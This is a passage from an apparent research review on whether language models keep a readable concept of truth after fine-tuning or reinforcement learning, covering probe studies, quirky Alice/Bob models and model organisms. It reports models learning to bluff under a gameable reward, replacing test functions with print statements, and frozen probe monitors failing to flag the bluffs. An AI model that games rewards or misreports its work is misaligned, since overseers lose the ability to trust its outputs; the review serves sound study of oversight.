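The average fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer. The large gains for the worst groups show that the features already contained much of the information that the original final layer did not use.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the Waterbirds networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained without any birds on unusual backgrounds got only 38.4% right in its worst group of ordinary test images. With the backgrounds removed, it got 94% right, about the same as a network trained on balanced data.

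### Did the training produce those features?

Special training methods can also improve the worst group's accuracy, and researchers had often assumed they did so by producing better features. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with several of these methods. The best known, group DRO, uses information about each example's group to focus on the group with the highest loss.

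On Waterbirds, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After the last layer was retrained, group DRO reached 90% and ordinary training 91.1%. Across six datasets, no special method beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 points once both had a retrained last layer, so almost all of the special methods' advantage had come from a better last layer.

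But a good feature may have existed before fine-tuning. The Waterbirds networks started from a model pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a final layer to that model using balanced data, without training the rest of the model on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. Fine-tuning raised this to 92.9%. For a larger model with more pretraining, fine-tuning raised it only from 94% to 94.3%.

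Waterbirds is therefore mostly evidence that fine-tuning on data with a shortcut preserves a concept the model already has. On the other image datasets, training improved the features of every model tested, so it also sharpened the concept. Networks that started from random weights did much worse than pretrained ones on Waterbirds and satellite images, and somewhat worse on CelebA. Large language models are more like the pretrained networks, but only for concepts they already represent well.

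More recent work has explained some of these results and narrowed the claim that retraining the last layer is "sufficient". Holstege and colleagues describe such methods as remarkably effective but sometimes not enough. They also note that most of these methods require developers to know about the shortcut and have labels for it. For example, a team that doesn't know its grader favours long variable names can't balance its data for name length.

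### How an easy shortcut slows down the right concept

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied how hard the shortcut was to learn compared with the concept. Each input was a list of +1s and −1s. The concept was the product of some of the entries, and the shortcut was the product of others. A product of ten entries is much harder for a network to learn than a product of four. The labels always matched the concept, and the networks started from random weights.

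Simpler shortcuts and stronger correlations both slowed down learning of the concept, and even a shortcut almost as hard as the concept caused a delay. Qiu and colleagues derived the size of the effect for a network that has already learned the shortcut as well as possible but hasn't started on the concept. Let λ be the share of examples where the two agree. The network then gives the shortcut's answer with confidence λ, which leaves two kinds of error:

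- where the shortcut is right (a share λ of examples), the remaining error is 1 − λ;
- where it is wrong (a share 1 − λ), the remaining error is λ.

The average is 2λ(1 − λ). Without a useful shortcut, the network would be guessing and the error would be 1/2. The signal for learning the concept is therefore

4λ(1 − λ)

times as strong as it would be without the shortcut. With 90% agreement, this is 0.36. With 99% it is about 0.04, and with perfect agreement it is zero. In the experiments, networks still learned the concept fully at 99%, but they had an unlimited supply of new examples. With limited data, slower learning also led to worse final performance.

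Kirichenko and colleagues had seen something similar in images made of two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, which served as the shortcut, and the bottom half showed a harder pair of categories that determined the label. When the shortcut always matched the label, networks trained from scratch got every example in their worst group wrong. A balanced probe could still recover the concept well if the bottom half showed digits or clothing, but not if it showed cars and trucks. When the shortcut matched the label 99% of the time, the probe worked well even for cars and trucks.

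Qiu and colleagues also suggest why retraining the last layer works. Their networks learned the shortcut and the concept in largely separate groups of neurons. Unless the correlation was weak, the shortcut neurons remained after the network had learned the concept. Retraining reduced the weight of these neurons in the output. The separation may be cleaner than in a language model, because the concept and the shortcut depended on different parts of the input.

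In all these experiments, the exceptions had correct labels, which pushed the network towards the concept. A grader that follows the shortcut labels those exceptions wrongly. Once the model learns the shortcut, it fits every label, so no error remains to push it towards the concept, whatever the value of λ. Training could still strengthen the concept early on, since the concept predicts 90% of the labels in the variable-name example. But the benchmarks are an easier test than training on that grader's verdicts, and a model that didn't learn the concept in pretraining would be most at risk.

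### When the teacher relies on a shortcut

A weak teacher can pass its shortcut on to a stronger student. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied a teacher that trains on data where one group is rare, such as waterbirds on land, and then labels new images for the student. The student's improvement over its teacher depends on how much the rare group's share differs between the teacher's training data and the student's images.

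In their theory, let t be the rare group's share of the teacher's data and s its share of the student's. Suppose the two models represent the shortcut in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data. On a balanced test, the part of each model's error that comes from the shortcut is

teacher: D(0.5 − t)²

student: D(s − t)²

where D is larger when the teacher's features separate the groups more strongly. If the rare group makes up 5% of both datasets, the student's shortcut error is zero, while the teacher's is about 0.2D. If the student's data is perfectly balanced instead, its shortcut error is also about 0.2D, the same as its teacher's. The student may still improve by averaging out other errors, but it can also end up worse than its teacher if the two shares differ enough and D is large.

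More balanced data could hurt the student because the teacher labels that data. A teacher that relies on backgrounds makes most of its mistakes on birds with unusual backgrounds, so adding more of those birds probably gives the student more systematic errors to learn.

Experiments on four image datasets showed the same pattern. Students outperformed teachers trained on data with the shortcut when the students' data had the same share of rare-group examples as the teachers' data, but this advantage shrank as the students' data became more balanced. When the teachers were trained on balanced data, adding rare-group examples to the students' data helped. For code, this suggests that a wider variety of programs won't fix a grader's bias if the same grader labels them all.

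Liu and colleagues kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained only the final layer, so their results concern the readout. In the OpenAI experiment, by contrast, training on weak labels improved the student's activations.

They also found a partial remedy that doesn't require identifying the shortcut. After the usual training, they retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that penalises disagreement with the teacher less severely. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds, the worst group's accuracy rose by an average of 21% relative to the student's earlier score. When the teacher had relied on the shortcut and the student's data was balanced, the confident examples included fewer from the rare group, so selecting them left out many of the images the teacher was most likely to have mislabelled.

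## Models trained to give wrong answers

Fine-tuning can make a language model's answers much worse while leaving the right answer almost as easy to read from its activations. Several experiments found this by training models on wrong or one-sided answers and then fitting probes with trusted labels. Much of the evidence comes from models trained specifically for such tests, and in the best-known experiment the same training also taught the models the right answers.

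### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues put together 12 sets of yes-or-no questions and labeled each set twice, once correctly and once by a plausible but wrong rule. In one set, the model sees an equation such as "45 + 32 = 87" and judges whether it is true. Under the wrong rule, an equation counts as true only if the first digit of its result is one too high, so 87 is labeled true and the real answer, 77, is labeled false.

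Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight pretrained models, with between 410 million and 12 billion weights, on each set of questions separately, producing 96 "quirky" models. Training rewarded the correct answer when the prompt contained the name Alice and the wrong answer when it contained the name Bob.

With correct labels for Bob's prompts, which the model had learned to answer wrongly, a probe on the final layer reached an AUROC of 0.862 on the hardest quarter of the questions. The AUROC for Alice's prompts, which the model had learned to answer correctly, was 0.867. A probe could therefore read the truth almost as well on Bob's prompts as on Alice's.

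In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues fitted a probe using only labels from Alice's prompts, then applied it unchanged to Bob's. This mimics a case where people can check a model's answers in some situations but not in others. On Alice's prompts, "this is true" and "the model will say this is true" have the same labels, so a probe could learn either one, and only its results on Bob's prompts show which it learned.

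The score for these probes, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, is the share of a performance gap that they recover, measured here in AUROC for the correct answer. The bottom of the gap is the score of a probe that learned Bob's wrong labels in Bob's prompts (0.53 on average), and the top is the score of a probe that learned the correct labels in Alice's prompts (0.89). A probe that only predicted the model's output would therefore recover roughly none of the gap. The best method recovered 89% of it, or an AUROC of about 0.85. This method runs each question through the model twice, once with each possible answer attached, and gives both sets of activations to a logistic regression. An ordinary logistic regression on the last token of the prompt recovered 81%.

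The strictest test combined both difficulties by fitting probes on Alice's easiest questions and testing them on Bob's hardest. The best method still recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79.

The results behind these averages vary widely. On science questions, the same method recovered only 40% of the gap in the strictest test. On two other sets, about capital cities and who wrote which books, the models barely learned the wrong answers, so there was little gap to recover. The fine-tuning method also had a small effect. Mallen and colleagues trained most of the models with low-rank adapters. When they repeated the strictest test with full fine-tuning on all but the largest model, the share of the gap recovered fell from 76% to 69%.

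### Why the middle layers worked best

How well probes fitted on Alice's prompts worked on Bob's depended on the layer. Early layers held little information about the answer. In the middle layers, the probes usually still tracked the truth on Bob's prompts. In later layers the results were less predictable, and some probes tracked the model's output instead, so they were wrong whenever Bob was.

A likely reason is that the later layers prepare the next word. The direction that best separates Alice's true and false statements there may correspond to the word the model is about to write, which changes with the name. The truth was still present in the last layer, since the probe with correct labels for Bob's prompts reached 0.862 there, but in the later layers a direction learned with one name did not mean the same thing with the other.

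A researcher can't spot this problem by testing the probe on more of Alice's prompts, because both kinds of probe do well on them. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the earliest layer where the probe reaches 95% of the best layer's margin over guessing. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, its margin over guessing (0.50) is 0.40, so the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.88. The figures of 89% and 75% both depend on this rule.

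They also ran the transfer in reverse, fitting probes to Bob's labels on Bob's prompts and testing them on Alice's. These probes tended to keep following Bob's wrong rule even though the model was now answering correctly. The model seems to have worked out both answers whichever name appeared. The truth therefore had no special status in the activations, and which answer a probe found depended on the labels used to fit it.

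### The same training also taught the right answers

The main weakness of this experiment is that half of the models' task was to answer the same kinds of questions correctly, as Alice, so the training may have preserved their concept of truth, or even sharpened it. The experiment also compares two names within one fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show how readable the truth was before fine-tuning.

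The model has no such help in the running example with the two-test grader. The prompt contains no name that marks the wrong verdicts, and there is no second set of labels with the right verdicts for the same kinds of program.

The Alice and Bob experiment is a better match for feedback whose quality varies with the context. Mallen and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned on a mixture of good code and low-quality code with security holes. The model might learn to write insecure code whenever a prompt resembles the low-quality part of the data. A probe for security holes, fitted on examples that people can label confidently, might still work on that insecure code. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could instead always rely on a rule that departs from the truth only where nobody can check, and their main experiments don't cover that case.

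### Forgetting how to say "I don't know"

A model can also learn to give wrong answers from training data whose answers are all right. If every question in the data has an answer, the model gets no practice in admitting ignorance. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an assistant model, Llama 3.1 8B, on HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions that require several pieces of information. After this training, the model was much more likely to invent an answer to a question that had none.

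Shi and colleagues then fitted probes to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Refitted probes had a high AUROC in every layer of the fine-tuned model, and so did frozen probes from the original model. The probes could still separate the two kinds of question even though the model's own answers got worse, which suggests a change in the readout. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern with adapters and with full fine-tuning.

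When Shi and colleagues retrained the model on examples that included refusals, much of its earlier behaviour returned after only 60 weight updates. They take this as a sign that the model had continued to represent which questions it couldn't answer. The recovery is weaker evidence than the probes, since 60 updates may be enough to teach a model from scratch to refuse a recognisable type of question.

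They also tried to repair the model without further training. They looked for neurons that mattered for admitting ignorance, mattered little for the new task, and had changed a lot during fine-tuning. They restored these neurons to their original values, then adjusted them to fit the rest of the fine-tuned network. Across five test sets, the average F1 score for identifying unanswerable questions, which penalises both missed cases and needless refusals, rose from 52.0 to 72.8. Accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed (30.65% before the repair, 30.3% after). However, much of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right neurons, since restoring the same number of randomly chosen neurons, with the same adjustment, raised the F1 score to 65.4.

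It is also unclear what the probes detected. The experiment used FalseQA, whose unanswerable questions rest on false premises, and the wording alone may give many of them away. A probe could separate answerable from unanswerable questions by detecting that a question is strange, without detecting anything about the limits of the model's knowledge. A classifier that uses only word counts, like the one in Laubrock's authorship experiment, would show how much of the result comes from the wording.

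### Answers before and after ordinary post-training

Laubrock studied publicly released models instead of models with planted faults. In the task described earlier, six families of models classified German chat messages, newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters as AI-written or human-written. Refitted probes did well on all three, with a median sensitivity (d′) of 1.35, 2.66 and 3.70 respectively. The d′ of the models' own answers was often close to zero or negative.

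Post-training made the answers worse on average. It lowered their d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, with a mean change of −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). For example, Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on the textbook summaries. All six families declined on average, though two only slightly. When Laubrock averaged over three wordings of the prompt, the mean change was −0.29.

This loss is more in how the models ranked the texts than in their accuracy. Here, d′ measures whether a model leaned more strongly towards "AI" for texts that an AI had written. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same one-word answer to over 95% of the texts, so its accuracy could not fall much.

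Some of the developers had published a copy of their model after each stage of post-training. In most cases the decline had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages, which used preferences or rewards, added little to it.

Supervised fine-tuning had the opposite effect on the negated statements discussed earlier, where it corrected several models' answers. The training data may explain the difference. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. A sample of the data for Apertus, another of the models, showed a similar pattern. Fine-tuning may therefore improve judgments that the data includes and disrupt those it leaves out. Two datasets aren't enough to establish this, and a search for set phrases will miss some requests.

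### Combining the layers of two models

A change in the readout could happen anywhere between the text and the answer. To locate it, Laubrock used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. This works without any adjustment here because the original and fine-tuned versions started from the same weights. These are the results for Apertus, which has 32 layers, on the textbook summaries:

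| Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–32 | d′ of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| Original | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Original | −0.50 |

The lowest eight layers determined the result. If fine-tuning had changed only the last step before the answer, the upper layers would have determined it instead. In OLMo 2, the first six fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the whole decline. This is surprising because fine-tuning usually changes activations most near the output. Evidently, the largest changes aren't necessarily the ones that matter for a particular judgment.

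The combined model in the last row of the table did much worse than the fully fine-tuned model, so joining two models can itself change the results. Laubrock checked for this with a task that fine-tuning had barely affected, judging whether assorted factual claims were true, and the combined models stayed close to the originals. But the models were already good at that task, and a small disturbance can more easily reorder the answers on a task where they perform near chance.

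Activation patching can show which part of the prompt matters, which stitching can't do because the lower layers process the whole prompt. It runs one model on a prompt and, at a chosen layer, replaces the activations of certain tokens with those from the other model. Laubrock did this halfway through Apertus's layers. Inserting the fine-tuned model's activations for the tokens of the text left the original model's d′ at 0.43, while inserting them for the tokens after the text, which contain the question, lowered it to −0.42. Inserting the original model's activations for those later tokens raised the fine-tuned model's d′ from −0.04 to 0.41.

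By the middle of the network, then, the two versions had much the same information about the text but differed in what they had extracted from it to answer the question. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. In Apertus, though, when Laubrock inserted the lower-layer activations for the text into the original model, they accounted for 22% to 46% of the difference, so the representation of the text had changed in those layers too.

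### A repair in the representation itself

The negated statements show more clearly that a change in the readout isn't the whole explanation. Laubrock took the fine-tuned OLMo 2's activations for the tokens of each statement at layer 12 and inserted them into the original model, leaving everything else unchanged, including the layers above. The original model's d′ rose from 0.34 to 2.59, which is 82% of the way to the fine-tuned model's 3.09.

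The original model's upper layers could already use a negated statement well once the lower layers represented it in the new way. The effect was almost as large (75%) when the statement came before the question, which means that fine-tuning had changed how the model represented negation, not just how it processed a statement after seeing the question.

The refitted probes couldn't have revealed this change at an earlier token, because they read the last token of the prompt, where they were already perfect before fine-tuning. The contribution of the statement's own activations also varied between models. In the three others that Laubrock tested, inserting these activations produced at most 19% to 45% of the improvement, depending on the model.

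### What 2,000 labels can change

The results so far compare models whose training differed in countless ways. In a more controlled experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned the original OLMo 2 7B with adapters on 20,000 ordinary conversations and, in most runs, 1,994 judgments about who had written a German news text. Some runs used correct labels and others used random ones. A further group of runs used a stereotype, labelling the more formal half of the texts "AI" whoever had written them, so half of those labels were wrong. This table gives the d′ of the models' answers, averaged over three runs:

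| Test texts | No judgments | Correct labels | Random labels | Stereotype labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar news texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Local newspaper | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.35 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | −0.29 |

Fine-tuning changed the answers a great deal but hardly changed the performance of the refitted probes. On the chat messages, the probes had a d′ of 1.42 before fine-tuning and between 1.32 and 1.45 afterwards, depending on the labels. On the local newspaper, they had a d′ of 3.14 before and between 2.93 and 3.14 afterwards. The chat messages are the better test because 3.14 is the highest value the newspaper texts allow.

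This partly answers the objection to the Alice and Bob experiment. The runs with random or stereotype labels never taught the model to judge authorship correctly, yet the information was still just as easy to recover. But authorship is an unusually robust example. A classifier that only counts words reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages, so a model that still processes the words is likely to keep the information. Whether a program is correct depends on what the program does, and if a model stops computing that, a probe may be unable to recover whether the program is correct.

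Correct labels can also teach a model to answer wrongly. After training on correctly labelled news, the model judged the chat messages less accurately than chance. The features that indicate AI authorship in news apparently indicate human authorship in chat messages. Laubrock also fitted a probe to news texts in the original model and applied it unchanged to the chat messages. On average, it scored the human-written messages as more AI-like than the AI-written ones (d′ = −0.44).

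Across messages, the fine-tuned model's answers correlated with that probe's scores, with a rank correlation of 0.68. After training on random labels, the correlation was only 0.04. Classifiers based on short sequences of words or letters in the same news texts matched the answers less well. The training therefore seems to have connected the answer to a feature the model already had. Although every label was right for the training texts, the readout that the training produced was wrong for another kind of text.

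A frozen probe would have given different results from a refitted one. At the tokens of the text, probes transferred between the original and fine-tuned models with almost no loss. At the last token, in the upper third of the network, transferred probes lost 2.09 in d′ on the local newspaper after training on correct labels, and 0.86 after training on random ones. Training on random labels therefore moved the concept's direction at the point where the model forms its answer, even though it had little effect on the answers.

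The experiment doesn't explain why the official version of OLMo 2 got worse at judging authorship. Its training used the full set of about 940,000 conversations and updated all of the model's weights. The runs with ordinary conversations alone, which used about 2% of that data, did not reproduce the decline.

### A separation that failed under paraphrase

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion weights. One version learned correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and the other learned plausible wrong answers. Linear probes separated the two versions' activations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. In four of the five models, the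 AUROC stayed above 0.99 on questions from a different benchmark.

The AUROC then fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded versions of the TruthfulQA questions. It made little difference whether Zolfaghari replaced individual words, restructured the sentences, or translated them into another language and back.

This probe was meant to tell the activations of one fine-tuned model from those of another, so such a fall is a less serious problem than it would be for a probe meant to detect the truth. Zolfaghari also trained pairs of adapters on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and probes could tell those apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer. Any fine-tuning run seems to leave a trace that a probe can recognise. The direction of this trace had little overlap with the direction that separated the honest and dishonest versions (the cosine was mostly below 0.05),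 so the trace may not account for the whole separation. Zolfaghari states that the study doesn't test whether the models still represented the truth.

The fall may have come from a change in the adapters rather than from the paraphrasing. The original computing environment was lost, so the adapters in the paraphrase test may have had different settings from those in the main experiment. If the probe had learned to recognise particular adapters, it could have failed on new ones whatever the wording. That would also explain why it worked on a completely different benchmark but not on paraphrases of the original questions.

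Mallen and colleagues provide a more relevant comparison, since they probed for the correct answer within a single model. When they replaced the usual prompt for one of their models, Mistral 7B, with a mixture of at least ten differently worded ones, the share of the gap that their best method recovered in the strictest test fell only from 87% to 83%. The share recovered by a method for finding the truth without labels fell from 67% to about zero. However, they fitted the probes on all the wordings, which makes this test easier than one with a new paraphrase. The direct test would be to fit a truth probe on one wording, in a model trained on wrong answers, and apply it to a different wording.

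### The model organism lottery

A "model organism" is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to show some behaviour. The quirky models are one example. Researchers usually make one by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which may not change the model in the same way that developing a fault during ordinary training would.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the choice of training method matters. They used seven methods to train 61 models, each with about 1 billion weights, to have one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Then they used four tools to try to discover the habits from the models'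 activations. One of these, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

The results varied widely between models that behaved alike. The habits were often hardest to find when the relevant examples were part of the developers' normal preference training instead of a separate run at the end. They were also hard to find in many of another 96 models, which had learned a habit by training on the answers of a model that already showed it. Activation oracles identified the habit an average of 41.1% of the time in the 61 directly trained models, but only 10.8% of the time in those that had learned it during normal preference training and 16.3% in models that had learned it from another model's answers. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gaps. The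 best training method for one habit or base model was often not the best for another, which makes it hard to correct for the effect.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the examples in a separate run are written in an unnatural style, and that this makes the result unusually easy to detect. If the same applies to truth probes, the quirky models may make the probes look better than they are, because these models also come from a separate, narrow run. But none of the four tools is a linear probe trained with correct labels. The habits also came from the training itself, whereas a model usually has some representation of the truth from pretraining. The study is a good reason to repeat the Alice and Bob experiment with other training methods, but it doesn't show that the result would change. This criticism applies less to Laubrock's comparison of public models, because their developers had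 trained them for ordinary use.

Crude training can also make a model harder to interpret. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 of the same models and found that some were generally damaged, though they showed their habits as often as the others. One of them repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations into the words they would make more likely, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. Its success correlated at 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With only 19 models, this can't establish that the damage hid the habits.

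Wang and colleagues recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of example answers alone, and then averaging the result with the original model:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ is the original weights and W₁ the fine-tuned ones. At q = 1 the model is fully fine-tuned, and lower values of q undo some of the damage at the risk of weakening the behaviour. The same method could improve the experiments on wrong answers. If a truth probe did badly on a fine-tuned model, researchers could lower q until the model's general abilities recovered and check whether it still gave the wrong answers. If the model still gave them and a refitted probe was accurate again, general damage would be the more likely cause of the probe's failure.

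## Reinforcement learning with a reward that can be gamed

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to make claims it can't support while leaving the truth easy to read from its activations. In the clearest experiment so far, ten models almost entirely stopped giving the honest answer, yet refitted probes still identified the right answer at least 97.5% of the time. Probes fitted before training still ranked the cases well, but at their old threshold they classified many of the models' false claims as true.

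### How a gameable reward differs from a wrong label

In supervised fine-tuning, the labels are set before training starts, so if 10% of them are wrong, the model trains on those errors regardless of what it outputs. In reinforcement learning, a flaw in the reward has no effect until the model writes a response that exploits it.

Suppose a model is trained with the two-test grader, and one in a hundred of its programs returns 7 for the list [7, 7] and 0 for everything else. A group of 16 programs then has about a 15% chance of containing this trick. If the task is hard and no other program in the group passes, the trick gets an advantage of about 3.9 and the others get about −0.26. Training makes the trick more likely, so it appears in more groups and receives more reward. Because the model trains on its own outputs, the share of wrong programs among those it learns from can rise from almost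 nothing to nearly all.

Honest work can benefit from the same loop. If honest attempts improve with practice, they earn more reward and may crowd out the trick.

### When bluffing pays better than trying

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a reward of this kind teaches a model to bluff. They start from the fact that a test can prove a program wrong but can't prove it right. If a grader rewards the verdict "correct" whenever its tests find no fault, the model can bluff by calling a faulty program correct, and it earns the reward if the tests miss the fault.

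Most of their experiments use logic puzzles in a simple language called Datalog, where a checker can verify every answer. Each puzzle gives some facts, some rules and a goal. Suppose the facts are p1 and p2, and the goal is p4. One rule derives p3 from p1 and p2, and another derives p4 from p3, so the goal is derivable. If the second rule instead derives p4 from p6, which is neither a given fact nor derivable from the rules, the goal is underivable.

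The model answers DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a complete list of everything that does follow from the facts. The reward is:

| Answer | Goal is derivable | Goal is underivable |
|---|---|---|
| DERIVABLE, valid proof | 1 | impossible |
| DERIVABLE, no valid proof | b | b (the bluff) |
| UNDERIVABLE, valid list | impossible | r |
| UNDERIVABLE, invalid list | 0 | 0 |

Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately gave a reward of b for an unproved claim, to imitate the verdict "correct" on code. They could have rewarded only valid proofs and lists.

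On an underivable puzzle, a bluff always earns b. An honest attempt earns r with probability p, where p is the share of the model's lists that the checker accepts, so it earns pr on average. Training compares each answer with the average of its group, so it should favour honest attempts when pr is greater than b, or

pr/b > 1

One of their models had p = 0.77. Suppose b is 0.6 and r is 0.7. An honest attempt then earns 0.54 on average, less than the bluff's 0.6, and pr/b is 0.90. In a group with four bluffs and four honest attempts, the bluffs average 0.03 above the group's mean reward and the attempts 0.03 below it, so bluffing becomes more common. If r is 0.9, an honest attempt earns 0.69, pr/b is 1.16 and training favours honesty. (This version of the method doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing would lower the threshold on this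 model to about 0.77.)

They tested the rule under seven conditions, including two code models and a model that could answer "I don't know" to maths questions. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where it mattered. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed.

When pr/b was below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved in time. At pr/b = 0.95, all four runs moved towards bluffing, then recovered to between 68% and 85% honest as the success rate p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. To test whether this improvement caused the recovery, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control that rewarded honest attempts by lottery. The average reward was the same at the start, but it didn't depend on whether the list was valid, so the model couldn't earn more by getting better. All four lottery runs at 0.95 collapsed.

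The rule doesn't account for derivable puzzles, where DERIVABLE is the right answer. Early in training, the push towards that answer on derivable puzzles carried over almost fully to underivable ones, as if all puzzles shared a single bias. Runs just above the threshold therefore became less honest before they recovered. The reverse happened when the reward for the honest verdict was too high. At pr/b = 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training.

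### What the probes found in the bluffing models

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted logistic regression probes for "derivable" to the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. They used 70% of a set of 800 puzzles for fitting and the rest for testing. Before reinforcement learning, the probe at layer 27 was 99% accurate on puzzles whose proofs are two levels deep. They then compared the ten runs on these puzzles that collapsed with the runs that ended honest:

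| Measurement after training | Ten collapsed runs | Honest runs |
|---|---|---|
| Underivable puzzles the model answered honestly | 0–1% | 68–100% |
| Accuracy of refitted probe | 97.5–98.8% | 97.5–99.6% |
| AUROC of frozen probe | 0.92–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Accuracy of frozen probe at its old threshold | 51–73% | 91–99.6% |

In the collapsed models, the frozen probe at its old threshold classified between 55% and 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable. A monitor that relied on it would often have failed to flag the bluff.

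The probe's scores show why. A score above 0 means "derivable". Underivable puzzles averaged between −9 and −18 in the honest models and between +2 and +13 in the collapsed models, where derivable puzzles averaged between +22 and +27. Much as in the earlier example where both means shift, scores crossed the threshold but mostly kept their order. A threshold of about 18 would fall between the two averages in all ten collapsed models, but a team would need trusted labels and the new model's activations to find it.

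The frozen AUROC fell slightly, so the change wasn't a pure shift. The drop also depended on the layer. At layer 25, the frozen probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all ten collapsed models, although Bottman and Oblomkov chose that layer after seeing the results.

The concept also survived on harder puzzles, with proofs three levels deep, where the probe was only 90% accurate to begin with. In the six runs that collapsed, refitted probes were still 88% to 90% accurate, and the frozen ones had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95.

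This is good evidence that a model can learn to bluff without losing the relevant concept, but the setting favoured that result. Bottman and Oblomkov had already fine-tuned the model on correctly solved puzzles, so the concept was very easy to read before the model began to bluff. The reward also remained higher for a valid proof than for an unproved claim, so the model still had an incentive to work out what follows from the rules. By contrast, the two-test grader gives the same reward to a correct program and a wrong one that passes. The probe results also cover only the logic puzzles and a single model with 3 billion weights.

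### Was the probe reading the truth or the coming answer?

The model answered nearly every puzzle correctly before the training, so the original probe could have learned either the truth or the answer the model was about to give, as could a probe fitted on Alice's prompts. As the models came to answer DERIVABLE to every puzzle, the probe's scores moved in the same direction, as we would expect if it were partly detecting the answer the model was about to give.

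Such a probe could still have a high AUROC in a collapsed model if the model gave DERIVABLE a slightly lower probability on underivable puzzles. Honesty in this experiment depends on the model's most likely answer, so a change of criterion alone can lower it from 99% to 0%. Comparing the log probabilities of the two verdicts, as Laubrock did for other tasks, would show whether the models' answer probabilities also still ranked derivable puzzles above underivable ones. The refitted probes avoid this ambiguity because their labels come from the logic of the puzzles, and in the collapsed models those labels no longer match the answers.

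*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) extends this argument to probes fitted on tasks where a model should answer truthfully, then used on tasks that call for deception. In the deceptive tasks, the true answer is the opposite of the answer the task calls for, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1.

The paper applies this to a truth probe with a reported AUROC of 0.261 after reinforcement learning that never trained against the probe. The same scores would give an AUROC of 0.739 for the answer the task called for, so the probe may have been tracking that answer all along, even though the low AUROC makes the model's representation of truth look reversed. According to the paper, a linear rule can still recover the truth in cases where such a probe reverses.

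### Do concept directions turn during reinforcement learning?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether reinforcement learning changes a concept's direction.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that tests their code. At first the models rewrote the tests but failed their own versions. They then went back to trying to solve the problems for a while, rarely succeeded, and finally learned to replace the tests with print statements. Limiting the reward for correct solutions brought on this last phase sooner, so here too the models turned to the exploit when legitimate attempts earned too little reward.

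Wu and Tang built directions for three concepts from pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in the concept. When they rebuilt the directions after training, each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, or an angle of at most about 8°. This held for both the models that had learned to hack and models trained without access to the tests.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small model with a public version trained by reinforcement learning. The directions that separated reasoning problems from factual questions in the two models had an average cosine of only 0.45, or an angle of about 63°. Refitted probes still separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly.

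| | Wu and Tang | Nabi |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Taking shortcuts, deception, awareness of evaluation | Reasoning problem or factual question |
| Inputs | Everyday sentences unrelated to code | Maths problems and trivia questions |
| Layers | 60–75% of the way through | All 28 |
| Models | Phi-4-mini (4 billion weights), Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 0.6B |
| Cosine with original direction | At least 0.99 | 0.45 on average, 0.17 at lowest |

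The choice of layers probably explains only a small part of the gap. Nabi's cosines were high in the earliest layers and lowest around layer 15, and they only partly recovered after that.

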